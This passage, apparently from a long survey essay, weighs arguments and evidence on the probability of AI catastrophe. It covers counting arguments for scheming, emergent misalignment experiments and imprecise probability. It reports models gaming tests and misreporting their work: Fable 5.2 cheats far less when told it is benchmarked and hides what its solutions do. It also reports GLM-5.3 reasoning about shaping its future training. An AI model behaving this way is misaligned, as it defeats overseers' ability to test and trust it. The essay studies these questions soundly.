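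Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle about frogs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as much food as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. They answer that a frog has no precise inner aim. It only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet, and they think the same is true of an AI.

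But the situations may change. A frog that snapped at every dot might go hungry in a pond full of floating black seeds, whatever we called its goal. An AI's first real chance to take power would also be a new situation, and we can't predict what the AI would do just by denying that it has a precise goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody knows which learned habits will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith adds that goals do seem to explain some human behaviour. People usually buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that planned in the same way would have goals in a fairly strong sense.

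Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, because it only returns forecasters to what they would have believed without the argument. Justifying it requires direct evidence that training works against scheming. They briefly offer some, arguing that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it could escape.

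### What the parallel leaves open

Carlsmith replied that people had to learn from evidence that generalisation succeeds. Before they had that evidence, it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight, and being wrong about overfitting doesn't mean they are wrong about scheming. If Bob goes golfing in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we learn something about how he likes to spend his time but very little about which restaurant he would choose.

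To apply the lesson to scheming, someone has to identify what generalising networks have in common and show that schemers lack it. Consistency across old and new examples doesn't separate the two, because a schemer also pursues the same goal before and after its release. Simplicity is a better candidate, but schemers may be able to have simpler goals than other AIs.

Another reader objected that Belrose and Pope were judging with hindsight. Early attempts to train networks presumably failed in many ways, including overfitting, until engineers found methods that worked, and nobody yet has such methods for scheming. Better methods are probably only part of the history, since the success of very large networks surprised people who had expected extra parameters to make overfitting worse. The comparison is also worrying because engineers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples,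 but a schemer would try to pass the tests.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters rather than functions, because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 20 parameters, each either 0 or 1. A simple function that depends on only five of them leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A complicated function that depends on 15 leaves five free, so only 2⁵ = 32 settings produce it. Addition takes far less information to specify than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings could correctly predict that a network will learn to add.

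This version avoids the absurd prediction about memorising, but it doesn't settle which goals are simple. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that simplicity favours schemers, because almost any goal could motivate a capable AI to give the right answers in training, and the goal's details could be left over from the random starting parameters. Another commenter cited a program that Langosco and colleagues had trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level of a video game. The program learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds corrected this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those rounds. But the program couldn't have schemed, so its correction is weak evidence about an AI that could.

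*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a preference for simple solutions can work against developers even when only perfectly aligned behaviour fits the training data best. Human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training might get stuck on a simpler rule that fits the data nearly as well.

Alex Turner proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open, but by 2024 he had come to think that counting arguments of this kind provide almost no evidence of scheming. He agrees that it is better to count parameter settings than functions. But he argues that nobody understands parameter settings well enough to say what share of them would lead to scheming, so nobody has worked out the improved argument in detail.

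Turner was discussing models that learn from text and then from a modest amount of human feedback. He explicitly left out models that developers train to act on their own, which have become much more important since then. He also remained worried about three dangers that don't depend on a model secretly acquiring a goal: people giving AI agents large projects, governments misusing AI, and competition pushing companies to automate their decisions.

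### Counting the ways to weight goals

The disagreement came up again in an online debate in May 2026, when a sceptic compared a randomly chosen goal to the random chord in Bertrand's paradox. The probability that the chord exceeds a certain length depends on the method used to draw it. The way we describe goals could also make some kinds seem more common than they are, just as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

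A defender of counting replied that the choice of weighting makes little difference, because friendly goals are rare under almost any weighting. The defender added that a weighting would have to include a lot of very specific information to make them common. The sceptic answered that this was just another counting argument, applied to weightings instead of goals.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only 10 are friendly. If every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, the friendly goals get 1% on average. The chance that they get more than half is less than one in 10²⁷⁰, so the defender is right about almost all weightings. But someone who treats all weightings as equally likely has no more reason to expect one goal than another, so the 1% comes only from counting 10 friendly goals out of 1,000.

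Now suppose that training multiplies the weight of each friendly goal by a factor f, perhaps because developers train on human writing and reward helpfulness. The probability of a friendly goal is then 10f / (10f + 990).

| Factor f | Probability of a friendly goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A forecaster who considers these five factors equally likely should give a friendly goal a probability of about 50%. If training could also work against friendly goals, the forecaster might instead consider 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 equally likely, which would lower the probability to about 12%. The sceptic is therefore right that counting weightings doesn't settle the matter. Anyone who sets r, the probability of catastrophe if precedent fails, by counting goals is in effect assuming that f is 1.

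The sceptic gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a tiny share would give it legs. Yet many intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection often favours them. We don't know how hard it would be to build a training process that favours AIs that spare people as reliably as natural selection favours legs.

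The defender is right that the weights can't strongly favour friendly goals without information about people, but training supplies a great deal of it. *Counting Arguments and AI* observes that present methods need enormous amounts of data, most of which comes from people, so it would be hard to build an intelligent system without teaching it a lot about human values. However, an AI can know what people value without valuing it, and a schemer would need that knowledge to behave well in training.

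In the defender's own rough estimates, most of the chance that an AI would be friendly comes from training. A random superintelligent network would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly. A network that had learned from human text would have about a 20% chance, and further training would raise that to perhaps 50%. The defender called these the first numbers that came to mind, but the original count has almost no influence on the 50% estimate.

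### What training has produced so far

Experiments on existing models provide better evidence about the weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from that work in which the same code was presented as material for a security course. Most of the broader bad behaviour disappeared, so the flawed code couldn't have been the whole cause. One explanation is that a language model represents the kind of author behind a text. Training it to supply flawed code without a good reason may shift that representation towards a malicious author, which would affect its answers on every subject.

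The 2026 experiments tested this by examining the model's internal activity. Training on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same pattern of activity, which the model already had before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused misalignment, and the rate rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4%.

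These results suggest that learned dispositions cluster in patterns familiar from human writing, some good and some bad. If fine-tuning drew a new goal at random from an enormous space, we wouldn't expect four unrelated kinds of data to activate the same existing pattern. This is evidence against the idea that any training mistake leads to an arbitrary goal. But one of these patterns resembles a villain, and a narrow set of bad examples was enough to bring it out.

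Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find models that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better on other subjects, and found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that earlier training partly determines the effects of a later training mistake.

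Fine-tuning a model on harmful data doesn't always produce the same misaligned persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

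Researchers also disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes explanations based on a hidden misaligned character, on the intentions that the training data imply, and on the training process itself. It compares models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one to separate the effect of harmful data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

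In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples. Højmark and Newman (2026) found something closer to Carlsmith's concern without trying to produce it, as they report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reviewing standard behavioural tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future training, although the tests hadn't mentioned training or future models. In some cases, it reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.

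Højmark and Newman worry because a model would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour effectively in training. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from trying to get high scores during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its actions.

The finding makes one of Carlsmith's assumptions more plausible, since a model can consider without prompting how training will affect its later behaviour. It doesn't support the idea that the goals a model protects will be arbitrary. The examples came from occasional passages of written reasoning, which may not fully explain why the model acted as it did.

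### How far the evidence reaches

These models are only indirect evidence about models powerful enough to take over. A more capable model might understand its developers' intentions better and follow them more reliably. It might also be better at recognising tests. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

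peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried adding one sentence to a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The sentence told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misdescribed its solutions in ways that hid what they were doing.

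peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. It still weakens Belrose and Pope's suggestion that networks would find abrupt changes in behaviour difficult, although an explicit sentence is much easier to notice than the subtle cues a schemer would need. It also means that a low rate of cheating in tests may be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which criticizes the case for catastrophe, accepts that goals may carry over imperfectly to new situations and that a system planning to disempower people would have reason to hide its plans. But it argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions.

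*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how several of these problems could combine. Developers might accidentally reward a bad goal, the goal might cover a longer period than they intended, and the system might then plan how to achieve it in new situations. The paper rates this path to a power-seeking model "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the circumstances in which people use the model and on which goals it tends to learn among those that fit its training.

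Researchers are beginning to measure those tendencies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could help developers find out why a model is becoming more deceptive and change the part of training responsible. To use them to forecast the behavior of much stronger models, we would also need evidence that the same pressures have similar effects in those models.

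## Whether an unprecedented outcome has a single probability

Someone who doubts that we can learn much about far stronger models from experiments on today's models might refuse to give catastrophe a single probability. On this view, a wide distribution is as unjustified as a high P(doom), because both assign exact probabilities that the evidence can't support.

### A range instead of a number

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief as a range or set of probabilities. Suppose Maya thinks the evidence rules out a probability of catastrophe below 1% or above 90%, but gives her no reason to prefer any figure in between. Philosophers often picture such a person as a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. Maya believes only what all the members agree on. They agree that catastrophe is more likely than winning a national lottery and less likely than drawing a card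 other than an ace from a full pack, but they disagree about whether it is more likely than a fair coin landing heads.

This differs from a credence of exactly 50%. Omar, who holds that credence, thinks catastrophe and heads are equally likely. If someone bends the coin so that heads has a 51% chance, he has to say that heads is more likely than catastrophe. Maya couldn't rank the two before and still can't, because some of her committee put catastrophe above 51% and others put it below.

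Omar can admit that he has very little evidence for his 50%. Suppose he has one coin that has come up heads in half of many thousands of tosses and another that may be biased in any direction. He gives heads a 50% probability on both. If he starts by treating every degree of bias in the second coin as equally likely, ten heads in a row would raise his probability of heads on its next toss to 11/12, or about 92%. The same run would hardly change his probability for the first coin. So Omar can give a single probability and still express his ignorance through how easily evidence would change it.

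Maya would question that starting assumption. If she treated all probabilities from 1% to 90% as equally likely, their average would be 45.5%. If she instead spread her belief evenly over the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) across the same range, the average would be about 34%. To get one number, she has to choose a way to spread her belief, called a base measure, and she has no reason to prefer either of these.

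Maya can still learn from evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if AI will turn out safe as if it will end in catastrophe. Each committee member revises their own probability, and the range moves from 1–90% to about 0.1–47%. A second, independent result of the same strength would lower the top of the range to about 8%. But if her range had covered every probability between 0% and 100%, it would never shrink, because some members would always be so close to certainty that the evidence hardly moved them. Since the range that looks most modest would prevent her from learning, Maya needs limits such as 1% and 90%, and she has to justify those numbers too.

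### Evidence that supports neither side

In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), John Norton distinguishes evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its denial. If nobody has tested a well for arsenic, the lack of a positive test fails to support the claim that the water is poisoned, whereas a careful test that finds no arsenic supports the claim that it is safe. Ordinary probabilities blur this difference because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1% because nobody has shown that it will happen also gives safety 99%, although nobody has shown that AI will be safe.

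A 50% probability of catastrophe seems neutral only when we consider just two possibilities. Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that no probability distribution can express complete ignorance. Suppose we know nothing that favours catastrophe, a middling future or flourishing, so we give each the same degree of support, I. If we combine the last two into "no catastrophe", we still have no reason to favour either claim, so "no catastrophe" must have the same support as catastrophe, which is still I. But if these degrees of support were probabilities, "no catastrophe" would have probability 2I, the sum of its two parts. I would then have to equal 2I, which is possible only if I is 0, and the three original probabilities wouldn't add up to 1.

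Philosophers usually blame the principle of indifference for such contradictions, but Norton blames the assumption that I is a probability. He reaches the same result with a story about a secret message containing a number that stands for one of the 16 logical combinations of "land" and "sea". The recipient then learns that the message uses a different code book, in which each number stands for the negation of what it meant before. Someone who has no idea whether "sea" is true also has no idea whether "not sea" is true, so the switch shouldn't change how strongly they believe the message. The only exceptions are statements that are true or false by logic alone.

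In Norton's state of ignorance, "AI will kill everyone" has exactly the same support as "AI will kill everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons". Very few people who think about AI are that ignorant. Anyone who finds the detailed story less believable already knows something about how plans go wrong. Norton's argument is a good reason not to present 50% as the neutral answer, but it does not settle how much a forecaster who has read the safety research can justifiably say.

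### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White argues that the old-fashioned answer of 1/2 was right. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises his argument, which uses a fair coin and a claim about which you have no evidence. A friend who knows whether the claim is true covers both faces of the coin and writes the claim on one and its denial on the other. You know the true statement is on the heads side, but you can't see which side that is. The coin lands with the claim showing.

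The coin has therefore landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so Maya should now have the same credence in heads as in the claim. Before the toss, her credence in heads was 50%, and we can suppose that her credence in the claim ranged from 1% to 90%. She could settle on 50% for both, but the toss seems to have told her nothing about the claim, so she should have given it 50% from the start. Otherwise, her credence in heads has to spread to 1–90%. If the denial had come up, it would have spread to 10–99%. Maya knows before the toss that one of these will happen, so she expects to give up her 50% credence in heads whatever she sees.

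Defenders of imprecise probability, such as James Joyce, can accept this. A committee member who gives the claim 90% should give heads 90% on seeing the claim face up, since the true statement is on the heads side, and 10% on seeing its denial. Both results are equally likely, so the member's expected credence in heads is still 50%. Maya's strange behaviour comes from combining many members who each update in this ordinary way.

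In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey thinks this defence fails. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires people's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs they expect to hold later. Topey argues that combining this principle with Joyce's account can produce inconsistent beliefs. If so, defenders of the account must either give a strong reason to reject the principle or accept a precise credence in White's example.

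Even if White is right about his coin, a forecaster can't simply assign a probability of 1/2 to an AI catastrophe, because the paradoxes of indifference come back once there are more possibilities to consider than a claim and its denial.

### Refusing bets

Another objection is that people with imprecise credences can turn down a guaranteed profit. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, uses this kind of case to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers Maya a bet that wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A moment later, she is offered the opposite bet, which wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees her $5. But with credences from 1% to 90%, her committee disagrees about each bet, so she seems free to refuse both. Anyone with a single probability would take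 at least one, since the first bet is worthwhile below 60% and the second is worthwhile above 40%.

Maya could reply that she would plan ahead and take both bets, since her whole committee agrees that $5 is better than nothing. But if she has already refused one bet, she can no longer get the guaranteed $5, and the other bet is an ordinary gamble on which the committee is divided.

A blunter challenge is to ask whether Maya would refuse a bet that pays a billion dollars if some unfamiliar claim is true and costs one cent if it is false. She can accept, because even at 1% the bet is worth about $10 million on average. The challenge is much harder for someone whose range goes down to 0, because some of that person's committee would rather keep the cent. No average can be calculated from Norton's ignorance value. Almost everyone would take the bet, which suggests that people rarely treat a claim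 as completely unknown when they have to act.

People do refuse less generous bets on subjects they know nothing about, which can suggest that they have no precise credence. *Shady gambles* (2008) gives another explanation. The person offering the bet may know more than you do, so the offer is a reason to suspect that you'd lose. With a credence of 50%, a bet that wins $15 or loses $10 is worth $2.50 on average, but if that suspicion lowers your credence below 40%, you should refuse. Since a bet on extinction can't pay out, these arguments apply to catastrophe only through other choices, such as how much to spend on preventing it.

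### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Maya's committee members disagree about probabilities, but they all have the same list of outcomes. With a new technology, the list may be incomplete. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss this problem, known as unawareness, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A person can't describe a possibility they have never thought of, but they can suspect one exists and add a "none of the above" hypothesis to the list.

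Suppose a forecaster assigns 70% to a list of outcomes, including 7% to catastrophes, and the remaining 30% to "none of the above." The total probability of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 7%, if no unlisted outcome is catastrophic, to 37%, if all of them are. To get a single number, the forecaster has to estimate how much of the 30% belongs to catastrophes.

The 30% is also hard to revise. To update the probability of a hypothesis, we ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and "something I haven't thought of" doesn't predict anything in particular. A forecaster can still learn from experience how often to expect possibilities they hadn't considered, and Steele and Stefánsson point out that people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce them. An accountant doing a familiar tax return can assign them little probability, while someone forecasting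 the effects of superintelligence should assign them a lot.

Thinking of a new possibility can change the odds between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. The suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so reducing the probability of every old explanation by the same proportion would be wrong. Similarly, a forecaster may have taken a model's good behaviour in tests as a sign of good goals. If it then occurs to the forecaster that models might recognise tests, that behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, which changes the odds between outcomes the forecaster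 had already considered.

Whether the outcomes covered by "none of the above" are mostly good or mostly bad depends partly on who wrote the list. A safety researcher's list may omit many remedies, as David Deutsch would expect, while what is missing from a company's list of things its product could do for customers will mostly be harms. Splitting the probability of unlisted outcomes evenly between good and bad applies the principle of indifference to outcomes that nobody can name. It is better to ask what kinds of surprise earlier lists missed, though there are few such lists to check for AI.

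### Evidence that fits both forecasts

Even with a complete list of outcomes, a forecaster might find that the evidence doesn't help to choose between them. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that this is true of AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable ways of thinking about the problem lead to roughly the same figure, given the available evidence. The probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even though that asteroid has never hit us. As astronomers keep measuring its orbit, people who started with very different estimates end up with similar ones.

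The post's argument about AI uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a pessimist gives a pessimistic model of AI a 90% chance of being right, and an optimist gives it 10%. How much new evidence should move them depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the pessimistic model is right, divided by its probability if an optimistic model is right. If a year's evidence is ten times as likely on the optimistic model, the pessimist falls to about 47% and the optimist to about 1%. According to the post, however, both models predict the history we have seen so far, in which AI improves and the world doesn't end, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. At a ratio of 1.1, the pessimist would move only to 90.8% and the optimist to 10.9%.

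The post attributes these starting opinions to what it calls frameworks, which it compares to programming languages. Solomonoff proposed giving simpler hypotheses more weight, and the language determines which hypotheses are simple. The post contrasts Yudkowsky, who has compared advanced AI to an approaching asteroid, with Nick Bostrom, who has compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Stories in which a misaligned optimizer kills everyone may be shorter, and so get more weight, in a language built around Yudkowsky's ideas than in one built around Bostrom's.

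Suppose one group of models gives catastrophe a 90% probability and another gives it 5%. A language that makes the 90% models ten bits shorter favours them by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so its user puts catastrophe at about 89.9%. A language that makes the 5% models ten bits shorter leads its user to about 5.1%. Both users reason perfectly from the same evidence. The length of a translation between the two languages limits how far apart their users' probabilities can be, so the post doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other. It also applies the argument to the probability of utopia, so an optimist who quotes a high figure has the same difficulty as a pessimist.

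More evidence may not help if people interpret it in opposite ways. The post imagines that a new model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook concludes that the risk has gone up because AI's abilities are outrunning human control. Someone else thinks it has gone down because the discovery will frighten governments into regulating AI while there is still time.

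The post also objects to how catastrophe is defined. Many people count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as catastrophe, but watching a simulated future for a limited time can't confirm that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Any program that classifies futures after a limited time will therefore misclassify some. This is a problem for a permanent loss of control, but much less of one for extinction, which a simulation can show as soon as it happens.

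### Whether everyday evidence can help

Existing evidence does not fit both models equally well. People who expect doom and people who don't usually disagree about how AI works as well as about the outcome, so they predict different experimental results. Suppose pessimists thought there was a 40% chance that models would start reasoning about their own training without being asked, and optimists thought there was a 10% chance. Observing this would favour the pessimists by four to one, or two bits. Ten independent results of that strength would provide 20 bits, enough to cancel the difference between the two languages in the example above. Emergent misalignment also provides evidence for the optimists, since it suggests that bad training leads to familiar human patterns more often than to arbitrary goals.

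Even the example of the security flaws can be partly settled. The optimist expects governments to respond and safety to improve. If neither has happened a few years later, the optimist's reading of the event looks worse.

The post also says that we could observe a thousand years of safe AI without overcoming our starting opinions. That holds only for some kinds of pessimism. If a model gives catastrophe a 1% chance every year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a thousand safe years would be strong evidence against that model. But they would be no evidence against a model in which AI is harmless until it passes a level of ability that it still hadn't reached. Yudkowsky's view is close to the second model, so the argument does apply to part of this dispute, most strongly to the claim that powerful AI will behave differently once it can take over.

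The post's own remedy is for pessimists and optimists to agree beforehand on an event that would come before a catastrophe and on what seeing it would mean. Both sides would then have to commit themselves before they could explain the result away. The post's example is an AI that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative. If pessimists gave this a 50% chance of happening by a certain date and optimists gave it 5%, seeing it by then would favour the pessimists by ten to one, and not seeing it would favour the optimists by almost two to one.

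### Low risk from limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how hard it is to get evidence about stronger systems from weaker ones. The report assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also argues that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly on the basis of experience with earlier models.

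Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

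The review's agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence about later models, because it is compatible with almost any opinion about what a much more powerful model would want. Suppose that catastrophe requires an AI that is both able and willing to take over. If the chance that it is able is 1%, an optimist who puts the chance that it is willing at 5% gets a total of 0.05%, and a pessimist who puts it at 80% gets 0.8%. Both can say that the risk is low. If the chance that it is able rises to 90%, their totals become 4.5% and 72%. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

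Better access to evidence doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the models could dangerously speed up AI research. Anthropic provided a private version of its report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Such a threshold resembles the agreed events the forum post recommends, except that people also have to agree on whether it has been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

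Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

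People's beliefs about how hard AI safety is also affect how they judge Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks its approach can solve the problems of AI safety, and that things look grim to someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that approach.

### Four ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne are more willing to calculate. In *AI Survival Stories*, they start from a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to control their own future, at some point in the next few thousand years. They then consider four ways in which humanity might survive:

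- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing given that the previous ones have failed. The table shows some possible inputs.

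| Barriers | Ban | Good goals | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that each of the four ways of surviving AI faces its own serious challenges, so a strong optimist can't justify giving them all a very high probability. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they haven't shown this for the third, in which AI's goals keep it from destroying us.

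One of their arguments is that companies will build AI workers to promote some people's interests over others', which will bring the AIs into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that countries also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight one another, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. To show that they would, someone would have to explain how, for instance through nuclear weapons and the people who control them. The comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one with Microsoft, since countries need people and an AI might not.

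Much like Gallow, Svarc answers their argument that AIs will seek power by saying that power can be useful without being worth pursuing whatever the consequences. Powerful AIs may also want to respect rules or avoid violence.

Svarc also thinks the evidence about present methods is weaker than it looks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite research in which models learned an unintended goal despite correct feedback. In one example, a model that was supposed to work out sums learned to ask the user at least one question first, even when it already had all the numbers. The researchers designed many of their examples to show the problem, and warned that these are little evidence of how common it is. The three philosophers also cite a list of alignment failures, but many of these don't involve the training technique they criticise.

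These are good objections to the arguments, but they don't show that AI's goals will probably be safe. Svarc calls claims about the psychology of future AI speculative and makes no specific ones. In the table, raising the chance of good goals from 60% to 90% cuts the probability of destruction from 23% to 6%, and the exchange doesn't settle which figure is right. If someone can say only that each way of surviving has between a 10% and a 90% chance of working, their probability of destruction could be anywhere from 0.01% to 66%.

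## Whether equal chances of great benefit and great harm cancel in a decision

People have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can narrow the probability of catastrophe to a single figure. The decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose that wellbeing now scores 100 and extinction scores 0. Novelty adds a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a great benefit, and otherwise things stay as they are. If the benefit brings wellbeing to B, the expected change is

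0.05 × (B − 100) − 0.05 × 100 = 0.05 × (B − 200).

Extinction would lower wellbeing by 100 points, so the two chances cancel only if the benefit would raise it by 100, which makes B 200. The expected change is −3.5 points if wellbeing can't rise above 130 and +40 if it can reach 1,000.

Raising both chances to 10% would double these results without changing their signs. Someone can therefore accept the symmetry argument, that novelty favours neither catastrophe nor flourishing, and still not know whether novelty is a reason for caution. With a limit of 130, wider uncertainty makes going ahead worse even though it spreads equally in both directions. But if B is 1,000, a person could think extinction eight times as likely as the great benefit and still expect to gain by going ahead.

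Extinction may not be the worst outcome. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum post, points out that people can easily imagine a permanent, total victory for their political enemies. If the catastrophe were a lasting tyranny that scored −100, the loss would be 200 points, and B would have to reach 300 for the two chances to cancel.

### Diminishing returns

A thousand dollars helps a poor family far more than it helps a billionaire. Suppose average wellbeing is 100 today and each doubling of income adds 10 points. People would then need eight times today's income to reach 130, about a thousand times to reach 200, and 90 doublings, or more than 10²⁷ times, to reach 1,000. If AI only made people richer, the benefits might never make up for an equal chance of extinction.

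The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simpler model, a planner decides how many years to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. The planner can stop at any time and keep the gains.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% of consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth v times consumption. A planner should continue as long as 10% is more than 1% × v, and stop when v reaches 10. If v starts at 6, the AI is worth using at first. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less from each extra purchase.

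The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
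| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

All three planners have the same beliefs about AI, but one accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and another accepts at most about one in forty. When γ is above 1, wellbeing also has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and v starting at 6, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing only from 100 to about 117, so the planner would refuse it if the risk of extinction were more than about 14%.

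Jones finds that planners will tolerate much more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, the way extra dollars do. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A planner who cared only about the length of present people's lives would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%. If the planner also discounted the future, counting each year 1% less than the year before, the limit would be 25%. Both limits are far above the risk that the cautious planners accept for the sake of consumption.

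Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, also accounts for economic growth that would happen without AI. This weakens the case for taking large risks, because people who refuse the AI still become richer, but more slowly.

### Staking everything

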